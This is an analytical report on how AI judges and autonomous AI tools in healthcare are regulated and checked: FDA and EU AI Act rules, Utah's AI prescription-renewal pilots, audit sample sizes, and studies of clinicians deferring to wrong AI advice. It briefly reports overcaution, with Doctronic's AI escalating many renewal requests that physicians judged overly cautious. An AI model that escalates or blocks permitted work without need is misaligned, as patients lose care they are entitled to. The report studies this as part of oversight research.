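The January 2026 version is more lenient about the third criterion. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a clinician one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate." Developers therefore have considerable room to decide that their software's single answer qualifies.

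Small details can determine whether a program is regulated as a device. A program that predicts long-term heart risk from established measurements such as blood pressure and smoking history can be exempt. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, it becomes a regulated device if it uses unvalidated inputs or predicts an imminent event.

Exempt software doesn't have to prove its accuracy to the FDA before release. Congress in effect relied on the clinician to catch the software's mistakes. That is reasonable for a drug-interaction alert that a pharmacist can look up in a minute, but much less so for an AI judge whose purpose is to save clinicians from reading the record.

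### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding requirements for "high-risk" AI. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or because its use is on a list that includes emergency patient triage, exam marking and decisions about public benefits.

Developers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and must examine the data for bias. For an AI judge, these requirements would cover the expert labels as well as the cases. Experts who agree at a kappa of 0.5 can't produce error-free labels, but "as far as possible" presumably allows for that.

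The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer has to state in the instructions. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act specifically mentions that they should be aware of automation bias. Like the FDA, the EU sets no general pass mark, and it leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

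For most uses on the list, the developer checks its own compliance. A company that sells an exam-marking judge can therefore meet the Act's requirements without any outside body testing the judge. Medical devices that need outside assessment go to a notified body, an organization that a national government has authorized to assess products.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Systems on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their developers significantly change the design, which gives developers a reason to release early and change little.

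### Three AI judges under these rules

The rules treat three similar-looking judges very differently:

| AI judge | United States | European Union | Outside check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads patients' scans | Medical device | Medical device; high-risk AI duties from August 2028 | Usually yes |
| Grades a hospital's AI-written notes | Probably not a device if it only measures quality | Probably not high-risk | None required |
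| Scores a developer's own safety evaluation | Examined, if at all, as evidence about the product | Same | None of the judge itself |

Software that analyzes medical images fails the first criterion for the American exemption, so an AI judge that reads scans for diagnosis is a medical device. A recent example is software for capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a tiny camera. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the FDA put this software in class II, its middle risk category, with special requirements to address dangers such as false positives and algorithm failure. The agency published the formal order on November 30, 2026, almost three years after it first applied the classification.

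Even here, the outside check is mostly of paperwork. The FDA normally reviews the developer's study and doesn't run the software on patients of its own choosing. Developers of later class II products can often show that their software is substantially equivalent to something already on the market. Small declines in performance could therefore add up from one product to the next, as the EMA feared with updates to PathAI's tool.

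The hospital's note grader is probably not a medical device, because it measures how often an AI writes unsafe summaries and makes no recommendation about any patient. According to Covington, the FDA has acknowledged that some or all generative AI uses now spreading through healthcare may fall outside its device oversight, without explaining which.

The answer is less clear if a doctor gets a warning from the judge that a summary omits a blood thinner, because the warning could affect treatment. The hospital might still qualify for the decision-support exemption if the doctor can check the warning against the record. If the judge passes a summary and no clinician reviews it, the exemption's central safeguard is missing. But the hospital can still argue that it never needed the exemption, because grading a document isn't diagnosing or treating a patient.

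The hospital's legal position may therefore hardly change when it goes from using AI to grade summaries to using it to decide which ones a doctor sees, although the danger to patients does. A better rule would depend on how the hospital uses the AI's verdict, and would require evidence of the AI's sensitivity before summaries that pass can go unread.

European law leaves a similar gap, since grading clinical notes is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The new American state laws on insurers' use of AI do not fill the gap either. Some require regular accuracy checks, but the laws apply to coverage decisions. The hospital remains responsible for the care it provides, but only its own staff have to be satisfied with the judge before release.

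Published research suggests that voluntary testing doesn't fill the gap. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 studies, and only one tested whether patients' race, gender or socioeconomic status biased a judge's verdicts. A biased judge could miss far more unsafe summaries for one group of patients than for another with almost no change in the hospital's average.

A company that makes a medical chatbot may test its safety by running 5,000 simulated conversations and having a language model judge whether each reply was safe. The judge isn't sold or used with patients, so it needs no FDA approval of its own. The FDA may examine the judge's scores as evidence about the chatbot if the chatbot is a medical device, but otherwise there is no application in which to examine them.

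The FDA began to consider this use directly in August 2026 with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with no legal force, open for public comment until October 19. The agency is considering a two-stage test in which developers first run a device through standard sets of test cases and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, the second stage could range from a test on old patient cases to a prospective trial.

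The experts who grade the results should be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA's statement that this "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM." Innolitics, a consultancy that builds AI judges for clients, takes this to mean that the FDA will accept one that is independent and qualified. The statement suggests the agency is open to the idea, but it sets no standard for being qualified.

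The consultancy's earlier proposal shows why a standard matters. It called for engineers and radiologists to audit the AI judge and accept more than 95% of its verdicts, while a second model checked the judge. A judge that passed every answer would meet that target if 4% of the answers were unsafe. The FDA should ask for the share of unsafe answers the judge catches, measured on a test that includes enough of them.

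Independence from the company removes a motive to grade generously, but it isn't enough, because models from different suppliers can make the same mistakes, as they did in the South African study.

The FDA also asks what a device should have to match when there is no single correct answer, and suggests either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. These standards are very different, because a panel is usually right more often than any one of its members. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the agency has not explained how developers should set their acceptance criteria, and argues that this question should come before the choice of test.

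Another proposal would let a device onto the market with weaker evidence if its maker monitored it more closely afterwards. Lenz observes that the FDA has allowed for this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. For an AI judge, the trade would make sense only if experts could find the judge's mistakes quickly after release, but rare mistakes among the cases it passes take the longest to find.

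The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must evaluate them for serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluators in many cases. Neither the Act nor the code specifies how closely an AI judge used in these evaluations must agree with experts. If an outside evaluator used an AI judge, the evaluation would be independent of the developer, but no one might have checked the judge.

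### Accreditation and assurance laboratories

Private organizations have offered to do some of what regulators don't. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The two organizations advise hospitals to set up AI governance, protect patients' privacy and data, monitor quality, report safety incidents confidentially, assess risk and bias, and train staff. They also advise hospitals to ask vendors how they validated their products and whether the test patients resembled the hospital's own.

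This guidance could apply to the note grader, since it covers a hospital's use of AI whether or not the software is a medical device. But it is voluntary and deals with the hospital's procedures. A reviewer could confirm that a committee approved the judge and that someone receives a monthly report without learning that the judge misses 60% of unsafe summaries. Good procedures make it more likely that someone will measure the miss rate, but they can't replace that measurement.

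*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national network of laboratories that would test the software itself. A developer would submit its model, and a laboratory would run it on patient data the developer had not seen and report how well it worked for different groups. The Coalition for Health AI later drafted rules for certifying such laboratories, including a requirement that they disclose conflicts of interest with developers.

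A laboratory of this kind would be an outside check, but vendors with weak products can decline to take part. Laboratories are also designed mainly for products that a company sells to many hospitals, whereas a hospital's judge may be a page of instructions that two employees wrote for a commercial language model. The hospital is unlikely to send those instructions away for certification, especially if its employees rewrite them every few months.

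It might be more useful for a laboratory to keep a shared set of test cases. Three specialists could label 1,000 AI-written summaries in a total of about 500 hours, and any number of hospitals could then test their judges on them. The FDA is considering shared tests for medical devices, according to Innolitics, and warns that public test sets can leak into models' training data, so the laboratory would have to keep the summaries secret and replace them periodically. Each hospital would still need to label a random sample of its own summaries.

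## Choosing which cases experts check after release

Few rules require a hospital to test its AI judge before release, so a lot depends on what its specialists check afterwards. They might have time to read a few hundred of the 20,000 summaries the judge grades. The best choice of cases depends on whether the hospital most wants to estimate how often the judge is wrong, notice when it gets worse, or catch dangerous summaries before they hurt someone.

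### How many cases are enough

Suppose the specialists read $n$ randomly chosen verdicts and find no errors. If the judge's true error rate is $r$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $r$ gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If experts check a random sample of 299 cases and find no errors, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the judge's error rate is below 1%. A judge that is wrong on 1% of cases or more would produce a sample with no errors less than 5% of the time.

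The total number of cases does not appear in the formula. Audit policies often specify a percentage anyway, and the same percentage can be worth very different amounts:

| Cases judged | 10% sample | Highest plausible error rate if the sample is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.15% |

A judge that is wrong on a tenth of its cases would get through a sample of 20 without an error 12% of the time. At the other end of the table, a hospital with 20,000 cases pays for 2,000 readings when 300 might have answered its question. (When the sample is a sizeable part of all the cases, the limit is slightly lower. For 20 out of 200 it is about 13%.)

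If the specialists find one error among 299 cases, the highest plausible error rate rises from just under 1% to 1.6%. To bring it back below 1%, they would need to check 473 cases in total, with no further errors. Specialists also miss some errors. If they miss one in five, finding none in 299 cases only supports an error rate below about 1.25%.

### Random, risk-based and low-confidence samples

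In a simple random sample, every case has the same chance of selection. The sample gives a fair estimate of the judge's overall error rate and can reveal a fault nobody thought to look for, but it is bad at finding rare errors. The better of the hospital's two judges passes 18,660 summaries, about 40 of them unsafe. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 40, specialists would have to read about 1,400 of the passed summaries, which would take more than 230 hours.

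The hospital can instead stratify by risk and check more of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 summaries belong to patients on blood thinners, and the judge is wrong on 5% of those. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 15 of these summaries, with a 46% chance that the judge was right about all 15. If specialists instead read 150 summaries from patients on blood thinners and 150 from everyone else, they will almost certainly find at least one of the judge's errors in the blood thinner group. However, the check on the other 19,000 summaries becomes weaker, because a sample with no errors would rule out error rates above 2% instead of about 1%. The analyst also has to weight the two groups' results to estimate the overall error rate.

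In a third design, specialists review the cases where the judge's confidence was lowest. Suppose the 1,000 passed summaries with the lowest confidence contain 25 of the 40 unsafe ones. Specialists who read all 1,000 would find those 25, whereas reading 1,000 chosen at random would find about two. This is the best use of specialists' time if the goal is to catch individual mistakes.

Checking only the doubtful cases produces no evidence about the 17,660 summaries that the judge passed confidently. Take the earlier example of a new drug that patients must stop before an operation. A judge that has never learned this will pass summaries that get it wrong with high confidence. If these errors raise the number of unsafe summaries in the confident group from 15 to 150, specialists who read only doubtful cases will still find their usual 25 and notice nothing. A random sample of 300 confident verdicts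 would include at least one of the 150 about 92% of the time.

That sample takes 50 hours, and most hospitals that rely on a confidence score should probably spend that time. Sampling low-confidence cases is impossible with a judge that never reports uncertainty, like the two best judges in the German exam study.

### The 10% rule for cervical smears

In American laboratories, technicians called cytotechnologists read cervical smears, and a pathologist doesn't have to see the ones they call negative. Since the 1990s, federal regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 have therefore required a second qualified person to rescreen at least 10% of these negative cases. The sample must include both randomly selected cases and cases from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The laboratory can't report results for the selected cases until the second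 reading is finished.

Suppose a laboratory calls 50,000 smears negative in a year and 250 of them are wrong. A perfect second reader who checks 10% will find about 25 of the errors, leaving about 225 women with a false all-clear. Checking 10% therefore protects few individual women, but it gives the laboratory a decent estimate of its error rate. It is much less useful for judging one cytotechnologist. Someone who calls 2,000 smears negative has 200 of them rescreened, which at the same error rate should reveal about one mistake. A colleague with twice the error rate would average two, and the laboratory could not tell them apart.

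The regulations also require a laboratory that finds a high-grade lesion or a cancer to recheck that woman's negative smears from the previous five years. When a patient comes to harm, a hospital could likewise recheck every earlier summary of that patient that the AI judge passed. Lawyers do a similar kind of rescreening when they sample the documents that software has discarded.

### Utah's prescription renewals

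In a staged release, experts check every case at first and then fewer as the AI proves reliable. This concentrates their time when the least is known about the system. It is good at catching mistakes that are common from the start but poor at catching problems that begin later, after a software update or a change in the patients.

Utah is testing this design on prescription renewals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company for up to 12 months at a time to see how its AI works in practice. The office's first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI decides whether to renew a clinician's prescription for another 30, 60 or 90 days.

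A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against records from Surescripts, a prescription data network, and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illnesses. It then approves the renewal or sends the request to a doctor. The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes blood pressure pills, antidepressants and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore.

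Published accounts differ on how many of these decisions doctors check. According to Dinsmore, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports a 10% sample, taken in the second phase.

The contract itself is the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It has three phases:

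1. For the first 250 patients in total, a physician reviews every decision before a renewal goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state later changed the first phase so that each group of medications advances separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves the move, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Dinsmore's figure of 250 per class therefore matches the amended rule. The office lists no change to the second phase, so physicians should still review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, and the 10% sample belongs to the third phase.

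The amendment is an improvement because it stratifies by risk. If 2% of requests were for blood thinners, the original 250 patients would have included about five people taking them, and the AI could have started renewing blood thinners on its own after that. Now physicians have to review 250 blood thinner renewals first. If they found no errors, the error rate for that group would be below 1.2% with 95% confidence.

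The third phase sets the number of reviews as a percentage of cases, so experts check few cases when volume is low. If the AI renews 400 prescriptions a month, a 5% sample is 20 cases and a 10% sample is 40. Even if experts find no errors in 40 cases, the error rate could still be 7%. Collecting 299 cases at the 10% rate would take more than seven months, and the system might change several times in that period. The state could fix this by requiring a minimum number of reviews each month as well as a percentage.

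Doctronic also promises in the agreement that an AI judge will review every patient interaction. In the third phase, the AI judge would therefore check most renewals without a doctor also checking them. The agreement doesn't describe any test comparing the judge with physicians.

### What Legion's pass marks prove

The Doctronic agreement lists what the company has to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. A later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, does set them. According to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before any prescription goes to the pharmacy, and they have to agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone out, and agreement has to be above 99%. After that, they review random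 samples every month.

Some cases go to a clinician regardless of these numbers. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* lists signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy-related changes and worsening symptoms among the triggers for this review.

More than 98% agreement in 250 cases allows at most four disagreements. With four, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3.6%. In the second stage, nine disagreements in 1,000 cases would pass, and the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%. At that rate, physicians would have objected to about 160 of the next 10,000 prescriptions the AI renewed.

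Whether an AI passes the first stage also depends heavily on luck. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 2% would pass 44% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would pass 13% of the time. If a company could make small adjustments and try again, an AI whose rate stayed at 3% would have about a one-in-three chance of passing within three attempts. The Utah office says a company that misses a benchmark does not advance. It should also decide beforehand how many attempts a company gets, and publish the results of all of them.

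The second stage is a much better test, because an AI with a disagreement rate of 1.5% would pass only about 7% of the time. But physicians review those 1,000 renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, so patients may already be taking the drug when the state learns of the AI's mistakes.

### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, when physicians still reviewed every case. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians accepted 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

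A second physician then reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information, and disagreed with most of those requests. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate, Fierce Healthcare reports.

The second physician never looked at renewals that the first had accepted, so the second review could raise the 91% figure to 97% but could not lower it. If the two physicians were equally strict and both reviewed every renewal, each would question 9%. They both questioned 3%, so the second would have questioned another 6% that the first accepted, leaving only 85% accepted by both.

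Other reasonable measures give different results. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals, and the first physician accepted 65 or 66 of them. It escalated the other 28, and the physician agreed with about 19 of those.

| What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|
| Either of two physicians accepts a recommended renewal | 97% |
| The first physician accepts a recommended renewal | 91% |
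| Both physicians accept a recommended renewal | About 85%, if they are equally strict |
| The first physician agrees with the AI's decision to renew or escalate | 85% |
| The AI escalates a request that the first physician would not simply have renewed | 75% |

The last row, the AI's sensitivity, matters most for safety. The AI recommended renewal for a quarter of the requests in which the physician saw a reason to wait. If we count only the cases in which both physicians had doubts, sensitivity rises to about 90%. These figures don't show that the AI endangered a quarter of those patients, because a physician's request for more information doesn't mean that renewal would have been harmful.

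The 85% agreement over all requests looks less impressive given that physicians would have renewed about 74% of them. A system that approved every request would have agreed with physicians about 74% of the time without escalating a case.

Both the 91% and the 97% fall short of the 98% that Legion needs. Legion's AI handles a narrower range of drugs and may well do better. But if a company can reach 98% only by asking a second physician about every disagreement, the pass mark means little until the state specifies how to count disagreements.

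A fixed pass mark may also be too strict, because physicians disagree among themselves. In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, officials report that the reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but they don't give the two rates. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's own guidance, *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies' public reports should compare disagreement with the AI to a measured rate of disagreement between people. That comparison would be far more informative than a single percentage, and the state should publish it with the number of cases used.

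Utah's officials welcomed the AI's overcaution and said they were in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Looser settings would spare some patients an unnecessary consultation, but would probably also let through more renewals that a physician would have questioned. The results so far come from the cautious version, so physicians would have to review new cases after any such change.

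### Who the reviewers were and what they saw

The physicians who reviewed the AI's decisions worked for Doctronic. They may have been honest, but their employer makes money from renewals and needs good results to advance to the next phase. Many of the disagreements were matters of judgment, where a small inclination to approve can shift the result by several points.

Doctronic also rated how serious the disagreements were. About three months into the pilot, it had rated all of them between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. This is mildly reassuring, although a patient on the wrong dose may not notice any harm within three months.

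The state has since started an independent evaluation and arranged for a third party to validate the company's data. Outside reviewers would remove the conflict of interest, but they could still miss errors if they see only what Doctronic's reviewers saw. The 97% refers to renewals that looked appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidney function has worsened and the patient doesn't know or doesn't mention it, the AI and the physician will both approve the renewal, and the review will count that as agreement.

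This could be a serious limitation for long-term drugs. In a May 6 memo, the Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) acknowledged that Surescripts data lack laboratory results, new diagnoses and notes from recent visits, and that this information is most useful in managing chronic disease. An auditor could test how much this matters by obtaining the full medical records of a few hundred randomly chosen patients and asking physicians to decide those patients' renewals again.

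The office chose not to require access to patients' records. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a requirement would have excluded many of the people the service might help most. The office instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients to link their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and note the reason when they refuse.

The memo argues that access to records can be optional, partly because the list of drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which the memo recommends current laboratory results, and the diuretic chlorthalidone, for which it recommends a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These conditions are sensible, but they weaken the case for making access to records optional.

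### The licensing board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Its members said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also wrote that renewals are not routine paperwork, because a physician has to consider the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that patients who skip this step may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

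The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that the AI asks about the same things a physician would. They saw no need for a suspension because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. They also noted that the board is only advisory, and complained that the 11 members who signed the letter had bypassed the rules on open meetings.

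The state's main argument is right about the first phase but doesn't address the board's objection to what comes later. If every renewal needs a clinical decision, a physician who samples 5% to 10% of them leaves at least 90% of patients without one. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, similarly complained that human review in such pilots becomes episodic instead of continuous. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals unless independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective.

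The state has a better argument in its May memo. Doctors in ordinary practice often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at the patient's recent tests, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without asking a doctor. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. If the AI asks more questions than a busy doctor, it might be safer than what patients get now, even if it is less careful than the review the board describes.

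However, neither side has shown what ordinary renewals are like. The office admits that there is little national data on how carefully doctors review them, and that it doesn't know how Doctronic's users differ from other patients. A fair comparison would have the same independent physicians review random samples of the AI's renewals and of ordinary ones, without knowing which were which.

The dispute has already changed the pilot. The office and the board set up a joint working group, and Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, or butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The state also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, so the shortage of experts now affects the people who decide which AI systems to try.

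### Where the pilots stand

Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its agreement ran until October 2026, and the office would decide on any extension. On December 1, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still operating under such an agreement.

Utah has meanwhile gone beyond prescription renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that three pilots added in October cover first prescriptions for acne, more prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that these pilots could eventually provide treatment without human review.

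The Utah office describes stricter stages for pilots like the acne one. At first, two independent Utah physicians review every prescription before it goes out. To advance, the AI has to go through hundreds of cases, agreeing with physicians at least 95% of the time and missing no "hard stops", such as pregnancy. Physicians then review its decisions weekly, and later they audit at least 10% each month. A serious adverse event returns the system to full review.

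Using two outside physicians fixes many of the problems with the Doctronic figures. The 95% threshold for new prescriptions seems oddly low, since Legion must reach 98% for renewals, though physicians may have more legitimate disagreements about a first prescription. The rule on hard stops is good, but meeting it may prove little. If only 15 of the first 300 patients had a condition that should have stopped the AI, and it caught all 15, it could still miss up to 18% of such patients in the long run.

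On November 24 the office posted a draft bill for 2027 that would write some of these distinctions into law. Review would count as meaningful only if, before each patient receives a result, a licensed clinician looks at it and is free to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic explains that checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them afterwards, would not count. By this definition, only the first phase of the Doctronic and Legion pilots includes meaningful review. The draft would still permit the later phases, but only under a temporary agreement with the state.

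## What a human signature adds

A hospital could meet the Utah draft bill's definition of meaningful review by having a doctor look at and sign every verdict of its AI judge. How much this protects patients depends on the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the signer notices and corrects.

Suppose the AI makes 1,000 errors in 20,000 cases (5%) and the doctor catches 40% of them. The other 600 errors, 3% of all cases, go out with the doctor's signature.

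| Errors the signer catches | Signed errors, share of all cases | Signed errors in 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 4% | 800 |
| 40% | 3% | 600 |
| 60% | 2% | 400 |
| 80% | 1% | 200 |
| 95% | 0.25% | 50 |

If the doctor catches 40% of the wrong verdicts, a signature adds little assurance that a given verdict is right. Before the review, 95% of verdicts are right. Of the 19,600 that the doctor signs unchanged, 19,000 are right, or about 97%.

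That assumes the doctor never overturns a correct verdict. If the doctor wrongly overturns 2% of the 19,000 correct ones, that adds 380 errors, for a total of 980. The review takes a great deal of the doctor's time and reduces the original total of 1,000 errors by 20.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure a catch rate by deliberately giving people some wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

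The experiment used a sham system that gave wrong advice 30% of the time, and few hospitals would buy one that inaccurate. It also compared right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice.

A pilot study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 made that comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Of the cancers the tool missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without it and 39% with it. The second figure is about the same as the 40% in the example above.

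The readers handled the tool's false alarms much better. They correctly dismissed 39% of those cases with the tool and only 21% without it. A false alarm gives a reader a spot to examine and reject, whereas a missed cancer comes with no mark. The hospital's judge makes the more dangerous kind of error when it passes an unsafe summary, because the doctor has no specific line to check.

Wrong advice from language models also misleads doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice,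 an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the three altered cases account for the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

### What it takes to catch an error

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and then kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

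The paper's counts also yield a catch rate. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physician had started with the right answer in 48 of those and kept it in 31. In the other 44, the physician had started with a wrong answer and never ended with the right one. The final answer was therefore right in 31 of the 92 decisions, or 34%.

To catch an AI's error, a physician has to know the right answer and stick to it. Here the physicians knew the right answer to 52% of the questions the AI got wrong and stuck to it in 65% of those cases, so they caught 34% of the errors. The 52% is well below their 71% accuracy on all the questions, presumably because the questions the AI got wrong were also hard for people.

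Another experiment shows the same overlap between doctors' errors and an AI's. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors talked to simulated patients with difficult conditions. An AI assistant ran during every consultation, but the doctors could see it in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8% of the consultations where they couldn't see it and 55.8% of those where they could. The difference could be due to chance, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker. But deference to the AI can't explain the 38.8%, because the doctors couldn't see its answer in those consultations.

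Doctors may defer less to AI in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, found that the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help were indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how often physicians caught the chatbot's mistakes, since similar notes can contain similar mistakes.

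### Experience, training and explanations

Experience usually helps reviewers catch AI errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The accuracy of residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%). However, the wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, so a trained resident had a good chance of noticing them, and both groups might have missed smaller errors.

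*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern on brain scans where the AI raised a false alarm. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable either way, though each group contributed only 30 readings.

Experts also have the opposite weakness. People often override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, and Medical Economics reports that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. An experienced signer may therefore catch more errors but also overturn more correct verdicts. A doctor's skills can also fade after years of approving an AI's work instead of doing the work.

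A course on AI is not enough protection against its errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, but the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Explanations have helped even less. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that in a study of skin diagnosis, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

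Citations had a bigger effect in the dermatology experiment. When the AI was wrong and physicians thought none of its sources supported its answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support it, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. The physicians judged this themselves, so some may have seen support in a source because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, the results suggest that a plausible source can make a wrong recommendation harder to reject. That is awkward for American regulators, who exempt some decision-support software on the condition that a professional can review the basis for its recommendations.

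### Changing the workflow

Researchers have tested several ways to have experts decide before seeing the AI's verdict. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that in the *Nature Medicine* study of nearly 800 participants, experienced physicians mostly resisted wrong advice but deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first.

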